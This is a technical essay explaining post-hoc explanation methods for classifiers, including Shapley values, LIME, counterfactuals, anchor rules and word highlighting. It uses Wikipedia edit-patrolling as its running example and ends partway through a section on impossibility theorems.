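# Post-hoc explanations of classifiers for people who must act on them without training in machine learning

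## The decision, the score and the person who must act

A post-hoc explanation is an account of why a trained machine-learning model gave a particular output. A separate procedure produces it after training, without changing the model. Developers offer these explanations to people who have to act on a model's output but did not build the model, such as Wikipedia patrollers, the volunteer editors who check recent changes to the encyclopedia and undo harmful ones. Suppose a patroller sees that the software has marked an edit as probably damaging. She can revert the edit, which restores the previous version of the page, or leave it alone. She can also read the article and its sources, which takes time she could spend on other edits.

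The mark exists because there are too many edits to read. *ORES* (Halfaker and Geiger, 2019), which describes the Wikimedia Foundation's scoring service for edits, reports that people edit the English Wikipedia about 142,000 times a day and that every edit goes live without review. Across all languages, people save roughly 290,000 edits a day. At six seconds per edit, patrollers would need 483 hours a day to check them all. If they checked only the tenth that a model picked out as most suspicious, they would need about 48 hours at the same pace.

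### From score to flag

The mark comes from a classifier, a model that assigns a case to a category. Here the case is an edit, and the categories are "damaging" and "not damaging". The classifier gives each new edit a score between 0 and 1, which people read as the estimated probability that the edit is damaging. This reading is sound only if the scores match how often edits are damaging, so that, for example, about 80 of every 100 edits that score 0.8 are damaging. Statisticians call this property calibration. Some deep-learning models give overconfident scores. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (2021), a survey of experiments on people who decide with a model's help, found little discussion of whether decision makers can interpret such numbers properly.

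Somebody then has to choose a threshold, the score above which the software marks an edit, and that mark is the flag the patroller sees. A lower threshold catches more damage and also flags more innocent edits. Two ratios describe the trade. Precision is the share of flagged edits that are damaging, and recall is the share of damaging edits that carry a flag. Halfaker and Geiger print the test counts for one English Wikipedia classifier:

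| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaging | 412 | 331 | 743 |
| Not damaging | 713 | 17,989 | 18,702 |
| Total | 1,125 | 18,320 | 19,445 |

Precision is 412 out of 1,125, or about 0.37 (the published summary puts it slightly lower, at 0.34). Recall is 412 out of 743, or about 0.55. A patroller who reverted every flagged edit without reading it would undo 412 damaging edits and 713 good ones. Overall accuracy is misleading here because damage is so rare. The classifier labels 94.6% of the edits correctly, but one that never flagged anything would label 96.2% correctly.

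An explanation of the flag is worth the patroller's time only if it helps her tell the 412 from the 713. It can't help her find the 331 damaging edits that have no flag.

### Explaining a model or reading it

Some models need no separate explanation because anyone can read them. Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prints one in full that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three, and it predicts no arrest for everyone else. The Wikipedia classifier in the table is a gradient-boosting model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. Its code is public, but nobody can look at the model and see why one edit scored 0.7. Rudin calls such a model a black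 box, and she uses the same term for any model that its owner keeps secret, however simple.

Rudin argues that people should make high-stakes decisions with readable models and stop explaining black boxes. An explanation that described exactly what the model computes would be equal to the model, and then nobody would need the model. So every explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model on 90% of cases, it is wrong on the other 10%, and the reader cannot tell which cases those are. It may also reproduce the model's outputs while citing features that the model never uses. Rudin also does not accept that readable models are usually less accurate when the data consist of meaningful recorded features. On data from one Florida county, the three rules above do as well as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score with more than 130 inputs that American courts use. She tentatively suggests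 a legal rule under which nobody could deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performed equally well.

Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, accept much of this for tabular data. They doubt that it applies to images and sound, and they note that some systems already exist or are closed to their users. For those systems, an explanation added afterwards is the only kind available. Most decision makers are in roughly this position. Even on Wikipedia, where volunteers could ask for a new classifier, Halfaker's team had to approve each one before it went live.

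Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) argue in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* that human experts also give reasons that don't retrace how they reached a judgement, and that others rely on those reasons anyway. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a colleague can question a doctor about her reasons and expose mistakes in them, while most explanation displays don't allow such questioning.

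*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) provides some recent evidence on how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model. The black box reached an AUC of 0.917 and the readable model 0.900. (AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one.) The paper concludes that its results lean against Rudin without settling the matter, since explanations recovered most of what the black box had learned. But a court or a bank might accept an AUC 0.017 lower for a model that its staff can read, so the same figures can also support Rudin's view. Either way, the people who build or buy the model make the choice, and the patroller has no part in it.

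### Who needs an explanation, and for what

A non-specialist here is a person without training in machine learning, who may well know the task better than the model's builders. In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) object to labels such as "layperson" and "end user" because they don't distinguish between different kinds of knowledge. Their scheme separates knowledge of machine learning, of the data domain and of the wider setting, and divides each into formal theory, skill with tools and personal experience. Under this scheme, an experienced patroller has no formal knowledge of boosting but much personal knowledge of vandalism, including the usual pranks and the articles that attract them. A content moderator knows the slang of the groups she moderates, and a fraud analyst knows what thieves tend to buy first with a stolen card.

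*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) describes engineers who hand over a model with a ranked list of influential variables and believe that they have made the model transparent. The people who receive the list want to know why one variable outweighs another, how the output would change if they intervened, and whether the data are trustworthy under all operating conditions, but the list contains none of this information.

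What people need from an explanation also depends on what they are going to do. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, distinguish six roles around a machine-learning system, including the person who makes the decision and the person it affects. The patroller, who makes the decision, needs to know whether to go along with the score for a particular edit. A newcomer whose first edit was removed wants to know why, and may want to contest the decision or do better next time, but a score of 0.82 doesn't help her with any of these.

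Wikipedia has a third kind of user, the volunteer who builds a patrolling tool on top of the model. Halfaker and Geiger observe that the people who query the scoring service directly are often developers or researchers. A tool builder must choose a threshold and decide how the flag will look, so she needs the precision and recall at each threshold she is considering. The reasons behind any single score matter much less to her.

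The interests of these people can conflict. Tomsett and colleagues describe a lender who fears that applicants will game a score once they understand it. In the same example, the employee who deals with the customer may only be passing on a decision that senior staff have already made. She then has no decision of her own to improve, but she needs an explanation she can repeat.

The explanations on offer come in seven main forms. The examples in the table are invented, and all of them concern one flagged edit.

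| Form | What the patroller might see |
|---|---|
| Score or confidence | "Probability of damage: 0.82" |
| Feature attribution (a signed share of the score for each input feature) | "Unregistered editor +0.20; text removed +0.15; source cited −0.05" |
| Counterfactual (a change to the input that would have changed the output) | "If the edit had kept the footnote, it would have no flag" |
| Example (similar past cases with their labels) | "Three similar edits; editors judged two of them damaging" |
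| Rule | "If an edit removes over 500 characters and has no summary, flag it" |
| Written reason | "This edit deletes sourced text and gives no reason" |
| Display of overall performance | "Of every 100 flagged edits, about 37 are damaging" |

LIME and Shapley values are the best-known procedures for computing feature attributions. The bare score and the display of overall performance also belong in the list, although they are not post-hoc explanations in the strict sense, since the score is the classifier's own output and the performance figures come from testing it. They belong there because they are easy to produce, the person has the same six seconds to read them, and there is little reason to show an elaborate explanation that helps no more than a plain score.

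### What studies measure

Researchers judge explanations by several outcomes. Understanding is how well a person can describe or predict what the model does. Trust is an attitude, which researchers mostly measure by questionnaire. Overreliance is the behaviour of following the classifier when it is wrong, and underreliance is the behaviour of rejecting it when it is right. Accuracy is the share of final decisions that are correct, and speed is how quickly people decide.

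An explanation can make a person more accurate while also making her rely too much on the classifier. Suppose that, on 100 edits, the classifier is right 80 times and a patroller working alone would be right 70 times. An explanation that persuades her to follow the classifier every time raises her accuracy from 70% to 80%, but her overreliance is then total, because she accepts all 20 errors. If a different explanation makes her warier, so that she rejects 10 of the 20 wrong outputs and 20 of the 80 right ones, she halves her overreliance but her accuracy drops back to 70%. To beat 80%, she has to reject more wrong outputs than right ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental papers, uses the term "appropriate reliance" for this ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

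Trust is a poor measure of whether an explanation helps the person using it. People can trust a system because it tends to agree with them, or distrust one that their job requires them to use. Hatherley and colleagues defend post-hoc explanations, but they cite an experiment in which explanations with no content produced about as much self-reported trust as real ones. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) treats the gap between what people report and how they behave in tests as the key to where post-hoc explanations fall short.

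A person can understand a classifier's score and still be unable to judge the case in front of them. For example, a patroller may correctly learn that edits by unregistered users get higher scores, but still not know whether a particular unregistered user has given the right date for a battle.

If reading an explanation added three seconds to the review of each flagged edit, daily patrolling would rise from 48 hours to about 72.

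The way researchers count reliance also affects their results. If they count every wrong output a patroller accepts as overreliance, they include mistakes the patroller would have made without the classifier. To avoid this, 20 of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had participants decide first, then see the classifier's output, then revise if they wished. But this reverses the order of events in patrolling, where the patroller sees the flag before reading. The review also found that 13 papers measured overreliance and only 8 measured underreliance. In a study that measures only overreliance, an explanation can look successful when it merely makes people suspicious of everything.

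No single kind of evidence covers all of these outcomes. Proofs, and tests on models without people, can show that an explanation misdescribes a model, but not what a patroller will do with the explanation. Researchers can use decision theory to set an upper limit on the benefit, by calculating how much better an ideal decision maker would do with the explanation than with the score alone, but a real decision maker may gain far less.

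Rogha (2023), in *Explain to Decide*, reports Doshi-Velez and Kim's distinction between two kinds of study that involve people: human-grounded evaluation, which uses lay participants on simplified tasks, and application-grounded evaluation, which uses the real application. Human-grounded experiments can assign explanations at random and so show that an explanation caused a change in behaviour. But their participants usually lack a patroller's or fraud analyst's knowledge of the task, which might let a person spot a bad explanation. Of the 22 papers in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 relied on lay participants or crowd workers, and 7 used a simulated system in place of a working model. Trials with working practitioners include people who know the task, but generally far fewer of them, because their time is expensive.

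Records from a deployed system cover real users and real stakes, often over several years, but they seldom include a control group. If reverts of newcomers' edits fall after a wiki turns on its flags, the flags may be the cause, or the wiki may have changed its welcome messages in the same month.

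## How explanations of a single score are computed

Most explanation procedures change a case and record how its score changes. They differ in which changes they try and how they summarize the results. An invented classifier, small enough to check by hand, can illustrate these differences. It uses three yes-or-no features of an edit: whether the editor is unregistered (A), whether the edit adds an informal word (B), and whether it adds a reference (C). These features allow eight combinations, each with a score.

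| Features present | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

If a column doesn't list a feature, that feature is at its baseline. The baselines are a registered editor, no informal word and no reference. The edit to explain has all three features, so it scores 0.40. This is above the threshold of 0.30, so the patroller sees a flag.

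In this model, each feature's effect depends on which other features are present. An unregistered editor adds 0.05 to the score of an otherwise plain edit, but 0.25 to the score of an edit with an informal word. A reference lowers the score of a plain edit by 0.02 and the score of an edit with both other features by 0.20. Giving each feature a single number therefore requires combining several different effects, and there is more than one reasonable way to do that.

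### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) use them to explain classifiers under the name SHAP, treating the features as players and the score as the winnings. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, Sarpong and Commey (2026) credit Štrumbelj and Kononenko with an earlier version of the idea.

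The procedure starts from the baseline, adds the features one at a time, and records how much each one changes the score. Because these changes can depend on the order in which features are added, it repeats this for every possible order (six for three features) and averages the changes for each feature.

| Order of arrival | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | +0.05 | +0.50 | −0.20 |
| A, C, B | +0.05 | +0.34 | −0.04 |
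| B, A, C | +0.25 | +0.30 | −0.20 |
| B, C, A | +0.20 | +0.30 | −0.15 |
| C, A, B | +0.03 | +0.34 | −0.02 |
| C, B, A | +0.20 | +0.17 | −0.02 |
| Average | +0.13 | +0.325 | −0.105 |

The averages are the Shapley values. They add up to 0.35, exactly the rise from the baseline score of 0.05 to the edit's 0.40. A patroller would see something like "informal word +0.33, unregistered editor +0.13, reference −0.11".

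The general formula for the share of feature *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where *F* is the set of all features, *S* runs over every set of features that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the score when only the features in *S* are present. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in *S* arrive before *i*. For the unregistered editor it is 1/3 when nothing has arrived yet, 1/6 when only the word has, 1/6 when only the reference has, and 1/3 when both have. The share is therefore 0.05/3 + 0.25/6 + 0.03/6 + 0.20/3 = 0.13, as in the table.

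Lundberg and Lee call the exact sum "local accuracy" and add two requirements. A missing feature must get a share of zero, and a feature's share must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. Shapley values are the only additive shares that meet all three requirements. They specify how to divide the score once the eight numbers are known, but they don't specify how to score an edit with a feature "absent", which matters a great deal.

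Exact calculation requires a score for every combination of features, which means 8 scores for three features and more than a million for twenty. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about twenty features. Beyond that, software usually averages over a random sample of feature orders. For ensembles of decision trees, though, such as the Wikipedia classifier whose test counts appear above, TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to compute exact values in a time that grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth.

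Payment companies need an explanation within milliseconds, so Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, train a second model to predict the classifier's Shapley values in one step. They report low error compared with a slower calculation. Still, an analyst using such a system would see the second model's estimate of how much each feature contributed to the classifier's score.

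The units can also confuse people. Software often divides the log-odds of the score, ln(*p*/(1−*p*)), rather than the score itself. On that scale the invented edit's shares are +0.87, +2.34 and −0.67, which add up to 2.54, the rise in log-odds from the baseline. Someone who expects probabilities will wonder how an informal word can have a share of 2.34.

### What an "absent" feature is

Every edit has an editor who is either registered or unregistered, so whoever computes the explanation must choose what to substitute when the editor's status is left out. The calculation above used a registered editor as the baseline. A developer on a wiki where most suspicious edits come from unregistered people might instead use an unregistered editor, or average over a background sample in which, say, 30% of editors are unregistered. The comparison below changes only how the editor's status is treated.

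| What stands in for an absent editor status | Baseline score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registered editor | 0.05 | +0.13 | +0.325 | −0.105 |
| Unregistered editor | 0.10 | 0 | +0.42 | −0.12 |
| 70% registered, 30% unregistered | 0.065 | +0.091 | +0.3535 | −0.1095 |

All three rows are correct Shapley values for the same edit and the same classifier. The values in each row add up to the difference between 0.40 and that row's baseline score, and the baselines differ. The same edit from a registered editor would score 0.20 and carry no flag, but a patroller who reads "unregistered editor: 0" could easily conclude that the classifier does not use registration.

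When features are correlated, the explanation also depends on how unknown features are filled in. Suppose unregistered editors make 30% of all edits but 70% of those that add an informal word. A developer needs to score an edit knowing only that it has an informal word and no reference. If she fills in the editor from all edits, she gets 0.7 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.425. If she fills in the editor only from edits that have an informal word, she gets 0.3 × 0.35 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.525. The second method credits the word with its association with unregistered editors as well as its own effect on the score. It can also give a share to a feature the classifier doesn't use, if that feature is correlated with one it uses.

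Specialists disagree about which rule is right. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend ignoring the correlation in almost all uses, since respecting it confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland, writing about risk management, prefer to respect it, because otherwise the calculation relies on scores for cases that never occur. I don't think either rule is always better for a patroller. She needs the shares that ignore the correlation to learn what the classifier does with an editor's status, and the shares that respect it to learn which facts tend to go with high scores. The display won't normally show which kind she has.

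The founding paper, by Lundberg and Lee, is ambiguous about how to treat an absent feature. It defines absence in a way that respects correlation between features, then assumes the features are independent to make the calculation manageable. For tree models, *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) lists three treatments in common use. A developer can fix one baseline value per feature, follow both branches of the tree and weight each by the share of training cases that went that way, or fill in the missing feature with values from a background dataset and average the scores. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compare eight versions of Shapley values that differ only in how they treat absent features. They describe fixed baselines as quick to compute but highly sensitive to the value chosen.

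### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, approximates the classifier with a simple weighted sum that only has to hold near one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the procedure:

1. Make altered copies of the case by switching some of its features off at random.
2. Run the classifier on each copy and record the score.
3. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
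4. Fit a linear model to the scores, so that errors on heavily weighted copies cost more.

The fitted model *g* minimises

$$\sum_{z}\pi(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2,\qquad \pi(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where *f*(*z*) is the classifier's score for copy *z*, *D* is the distance between the copy and the original *x*, and σ is the width of the neighbourhood. The coefficients of *g* are the explanation. With yes-or-no features and ordinary straight-line distance, *D*² is just the number of features switched off.

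The invented edit has eight possible copies, so a program can use them all. If they all have equal weight, each coefficient is the average score with the feature minus the average score without it. The coefficient for the informal word is 0.3875 − 0.06 = 0.3275. As σ shrinks, copies with two or three features switched off lose their influence, and each coefficient approaches the full edit's score minus the score with only that feature removed. For the reference, this difference is 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20.

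| Neighbourhood | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | +0.1325 | +0.3275 | −0.1025 |
| σ = √3 ≈ 1.73 | +0.145 | +0.331 | −0.118 |
| σ = 0.75 × √3 ≈ 1.30 | +0.153 | +0.333 | −0.129 |
| σ = 0.5 | +0.198 | +0.340 | −0.196 |
| Only the nearest copies | +0.20 | +0.34 | −0.20 |

The weight of the informal word hardly changes between the top row and the bottom one, but the weight of the reference nearly doubles. The two middle widths are software defaults. In his textbook chapter *LIME*, Christoph Molnar gives the Python program's default for tabular data as 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, and asks where the 0.75 comes from. The default in the R version is the plain square root, according to another online chapter, *LIME and Neighborhood*. So two patrollers could receive different explanations of the same score because one tool uses the Python version and the other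 uses the R version, and neither would see the width on the screen.

In this example, changing the width cannot turn a plus into a minus, because each feature pushes the score in the same direction in every combination. Real classifiers are less regular. Molnar shows a single-feature curve where three widths give three different local slopes, which leaves it unclear whether the "true" effect is positive, negative or zero. The *LIME* page in the documentation of ELI5, a Python library, also warns that neighbourhoods of different sizes can produce opposite explanations. *Green LIME* (2025), which applies the statistical design of experiments to the method, describes the right width as still under discussion.

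LIME's coefficients also depend on chance, because a classifier with hundreds of features has too many possible copies to score them all, so LIME draws a random sample. Suppose it drew only four copies of the invented edit. With the full edit and the three copies missing one feature, the coefficients would be 0.20, 0.34 and −0.20. With the full edit and the three copies keeping only one feature, they would be 0.06, 0.31 and −0.01, and the reference would seem to have almost no effect. Four copies is a far smaller sample than LIME would normally use. Ribeiro and colleagues, who used 5,000 in one timing test, considered the method fairly robust to sampling noise. But *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME variants, lists instability among the method's five main problems, and *Regional Explanations* (2026) traces differences between runs to the random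 generation of copies.

A good fit does not guarantee a reliable explanation. ELI5 advises users to distrust an explanation whose linear model fits poorly, but adds that a good fit may only mean that the neighbourhood is too small to be interesting. The linear models for both four-copy samples above fit perfectly, yet their explanations disagree.

The developer also limits how many features the explanation may contain, to keep it readable. With equal weights and a limit of two, LIME would keep the informal word and the unregistered editor and drop the reference. The patroller would then see two reasons for the flag, but not that the reference counted in the edit's favour.

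Shapley values can also be computed by fitting a linear model, as LIME does. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, does this by replacing LIME's closeness weights. Its model must match the classifier exactly on the baseline and on the full edit, and with three features the six combinations in between have equal weight, so the fit can be worked out by hand. The calculation starts with the mean of each feature's effect on the plain edit and its effect on the full edit. For the unregistered editor these effects are 0.05 and 0.20, with a mean of 0.125. The means for the word and the reference are 0.32 and −0.11. The three means add up to 0.335, which is 0.015 short of the required 0.35, so the fit adds 0.005 to each. The results, 0.13, 0.325 and −0.105, are the same Shapley values as before.

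Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME for setting its weights by rule of thumb, which means its coefficients need not add up to the score. For the invented edit, LIME's linear model with equal weights gives 0.4025, while the classifier gives 0.40. That gap is too small to matter to someone patrolling Wikipedia. The width of the neighbourhood and the choice of baseline for Shapley values make a much bigger difference here.

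### Counterfactuals

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, find a counterfactual by keeping the classifier *f* fixed and searching for an altered case *x*′ that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

Here *y*′ is the target score and *d* measures how far the altered case is from the original. The program solves the problem repeatedly, increasing λ each time to give the score more weight, until the altered case scores close enough to *y*′.

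The squared term suits a target such as an average exam grade, but a flag disappears at any score under the threshold. If a developer set *y*′ to 0.30 for the invented edit and raised λ far enough, the search would choose the version with only the informal word, because its score of 0.35 is the closest to 0.30 in the table. That version would still be flagged. For flags, it makes more sense to look for the smallest change that brings the score below 0.30.

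Either of two single changes would remove the flag. Without the informal word, the edit scores 0.06, and with a registered editor it scores 0.20. Removing the reference raises the score to 0.60. If distance is the number of features changed, the first two changes tie, and the program or its developer has to pick one. "Without the informal word, this edit would have no flag" concerns the text in front of the patroller. "If the editor had been registered, this edit would have no flag" is equally true of the classifier but concerns only who made the edit. A patroller may want to know this, since it could be a reason to discount the flag.

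In one example, Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. For the black students in the example, the nearest case with an average predicted grade involved changing their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. The nearest case also depended on how distance was measured. For one black student with a grade average of 3.3 and an exam score of 28.0, plain squared distance gave a grade average of 5.3, which is outside the normal range, and an exam score of 28.9. A distance adjusted for how much each feature usually varies kept the grade average at 3.3 and raised the exam score to 33.5.

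The distance they recommend adds up the changes and divides each by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of its typical spread:

$$d(x,x')=\sum_{k}\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

This distance measure, which divides each feature's change by that feature's median absolute deviation, tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short. It doesn't work directly for yes-or-no features, because their median absolute deviation is zero whenever one answer is more common than the other. A developer with data like the invented edit's has to choose another measure, such as the number of features changed.

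Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several counterfactuals, since the closest one is not always the most useful. More recent work also uses counterfactuals to compute Shapley values. In two of the eight versions that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compare, the replacements for absent features come from altered cases that reach a chosen score, or from background cases whose scores fall in a chosen range. On Wikipedia, this would allow a comparison with unflagged edits, which is closer to what a patroller wonders about than a comparison with an average edit.

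### Rules

LIME does not indicate which other cases its coefficients apply to. A patroller who learns that the informal word counted for +0.33 in one edit cannot tell whether it will count for as much in the next. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Nothing Else Matters*, raise this objection to LIME, their earlier method, and propose if-then rules called anchors. An anchor is a set of facts about the case that, with high probability, keeps the classifier's output the same even if the other features change.

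They measure a rule by its precision, the share of cases satisfying the rule that receive the same output as the original case. Unlike the precision of a flag, this doesn't measure how often the classifier is right. A rule's coverage is the share of all cases to which it applies. They search for the shortest rule whose precision is at least 1 − ε, with ε set to 0.05 in their main tests. The search builds the rule one condition at a time, each time adding the condition that raises precision most.

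Suppose the program treats all eight combinations in the invented model as equally likely. The best single condition is the informal word. Three of the four combinations that contain it score above 0.30, so its precision is 0.75, which is too low. Adding the condition that the editor is unregistered leaves two combinations, both flagged, which raises precision to 1. The anchor is therefore "if an unregistered editor adds an informal word, flag the edit", and it covers a quarter of the combinations.

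Real edits are not spread evenly over the combinations. Suppose instead that the program draws the other features from edits in general. Of these, 30% come from unregistered editors and 5% add a reference, and the two are independent. An edit that adds an informal word goes unflagged only when a registered editor also adds a reference, which now happens in 0.70 × 0.05 = 3.5% of cases. The single condition therefore has a precision of 0.965 and passes the test. The explanation drops the editor's status and becomes "if an edit adds an informal word, flag it", although the classifier has not changed.

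Ribeiro and colleagues compared anchors with LIME on two public datasets, on income and hospital readmission. At every level of coverage, anchors predicted the classifier's output more accurately than LIME. The researchers concede that the conditions were favourable, because the classifiers behaved simply over most of the data. A few short rules covered 65% of the income cases and 81% of the hospital cases.

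Rules become less convenient near the threshold, where small differences in other features can change the output. *Interpretable machine learning for finding intermediate-mass black holes* (2023), an astronomy paper that applied anchors, notes that rules there can become complicated or cover very few cases. This is awkward for patrollers, who presumably most need help with borderline edits. *MAnchors* (2025) speeds up the search by reusing and adapting rules from earlier cases. In its formal statement of the method, the search picks the rule with the greatest coverage among those that meet the precision requirement with high probability.

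### Highlighted words

When the input is text, a program can treat each word as a feature and colour the words by their shares. To make a word absent, it deletes the word or replaces it with a placeholder. Molnar runs LIME on a YouTube comment that invites viewers to visit a channel, which a decision tree scores as spam with probability 0.99. In the five altered copies he prints, the score stays at 0.99 when "channel!" remains and falls to 0.17 when it is removed, so LIME singles out that word.

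Highlighting can reveal that an accurate classifier relies on irrelevant words. Ribeiro and colleagues trained one to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it labelled 94% of unseen posts correctly. LIME then highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A person with no training in machine learning can see that these words are a poor basis for the label because she knows what they mean.

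However, single words can be the wrong unit. In "he kicked the bucket in 1932", no word is informal by itself, and deleting one at a time leaves a sentence that is merely odd. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) lets users group words into larger segments before the program computes the shares. Participants in the study found the resulting explanations more useful than those of two automatic methods, but their opinions don't show whether they would have made better decisions.

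Integrated gradients, which Sarpong and Commey describe in their survey, explains a neural network's score without deleting words. It moves from a baseline input to the real one in small steps, typically 20 to 300, and adds up how steeply the score responds to each part of the input along the way. As before, the shares sum to the difference between the two inputs' scores and depend on the baseline.

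Highlighting also cannot show features that are outside the text, which matters on Wikipedia. In the invented edit, it can colour the informal word and the reference but not the editor's lack of an account. That feature has a Shapley value of +0.13, and removing it would clear the flag.

### Similar past edits

The simplest way to find similar cases is to measure the distance from the flagged edit to every edit in a labelled archive and show the nearest few with their labels. For the invented edit, these would be earlier edits in which unregistered editors added an informal word and a reference, followed by edits that differ from it in one feature.

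The results depend on the distance measure, as they do for LIME and counterfactuals. Two edits by unregistered editors are each one step away from the flagged edit. The one with a reference but no informal word scores 0.06, and the one with an informal word but no reference scores 0.60. A display that presents both as "similar" misrepresents how the classifier scores them. A developer can instead retrieve edits with similar scores, but those may have little in common with the edit on the screen.

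Examples also provide evidence about whether edits of this kind are damaging, because their labels come from people who judged the earlier edits. Shares, counterfactuals and rules describe only the classifier.

### Reasons in sentences

Many displays put the explanation into words. The interface that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested showed analysts a bar chart of Shapley values and short written reasons that the program derived from them. Such reasons are as accurate as the values they are derived from. For the invented edit, the text might read "flagged mainly because of an informal word, and partly because the editor is unregistered". Like the values, it would depend on the choice of baseline, but it would not mention that choice.

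A language model can write a much more fluent explanation. But if a developer gives it the text of the edit and the score and asks for a reason, the answer may not describe the classifier. Suppose a second classifier doesn't use informal words and computes the same score, 0.40, from other features. The language model would receive the same text and score, so it would have no basis for a different answer. It might attribute both scores to the informal word, which would be wrong for the second classifier. It might also say that the reference doesn't support the sentence, which neither classifier checks.

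That last remark is a second opinion on the edit, not an explanation of the score. It could still help the patroller, perhaps more than a correct explanation would, because it concerns whether the edit is good. But if she takes it for the classifier's reason, she will believe that the classifier reads references and may trust later flags more than she should. Developers can reduce this risk by giving the language model the computed shares and asking it only to put them into words, though someone then has to check that it does so.

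### The methods side by side

| Method | What it needs | What it returns | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | Scores for many combinations of features; a stand-in for absent features | A signed share for each feature, adding up to the rise from the baseline score | How does the difference between this score and the baseline score divide among the features? |
| LIME | Scores for altered copies; a neighbourhood width; a limit on the number of features | The coefficients of a local linear model | Which features move the score in cases close to this one? |
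| Counterfactual | A way to search altered cases; a distance; a list of features that may change | One or more changes to the input | What small change would have removed the flag? |
| Anchor rule | Scores for sampled cases; a source for the other features; a required precision | An if-then rule | Which facts are enough to keep the flag, whatever the other features are? |
| Word highlighting | Scores for text with pieces removed, or access to the network's gradients; a way to divide the text | Coloured words or phrases | Which parts of the text move the score? |
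| Similar past cases | A labelled archive; a distance | Earlier cases with their labels | How did people judge cases like this one? |
| Sentence derived from shares | Computed shares; a template or a language model | A short written reason | The same question as the shares behind it |
| Reason written freely by a language model | The text of the case and, usually, the score | A fluent written reason | What might someone say for or against this case? |

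## What mathematics and tests on models show about explanations

A patroller who reads "unregistered editor +0.13" will probably conclude that the same edit would have scored lower if a registered editor had made it. She would be right about the invented classifier, whose score would drop from 0.40 to 0.20, but the share alone doesn't justify her conclusion. The table below shows the classifier with two of its eight scores changed. As before, A is an unregistered editor, B an informal word and C a reference.

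| Features present | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented classifier | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Altered classifier | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The flagged edit has the same Shapley values under both classifiers: +0.13, +0.325 and −0.105. The two changes cancel out when the formula averages over the orders in which features are added. But under the altered classifier, the same edit from a registered editor scores 0.50, higher than 0.40. The patroller would see the same display in both cases, and her conclusion would be wrong in one of them.

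### Why a share can fail to predict a change

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves a general result of this kind for attribution methods that are both complete and linear. Completeness is another name for local accuracy, the requirement that the shares add up to the rise from the baseline score. A method is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the share it would get if its function were the whole model. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also requires a moderately rich class of models, meaning roughly that the class includes functions that can bend freely near one case without changing much elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

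The question is whether the score rises or falls when a feature moves slightly from its present value. A classifier with a single feature shows why the share can't answer it. Suppose the score *f* depends only on *x*, the number of characters an edit removes. There is only one share, so completeness fixes it:

$$\phi=f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

The right-hand side contains the curve's height at *x* and its average height over the background edits, but not its slope at *x*. In the next table, the baseline edit removes nothing, and the edit to explain removes 500 characters.

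| Characters removed | 0 | 300 | 450 | 500 | 550 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising classifier | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
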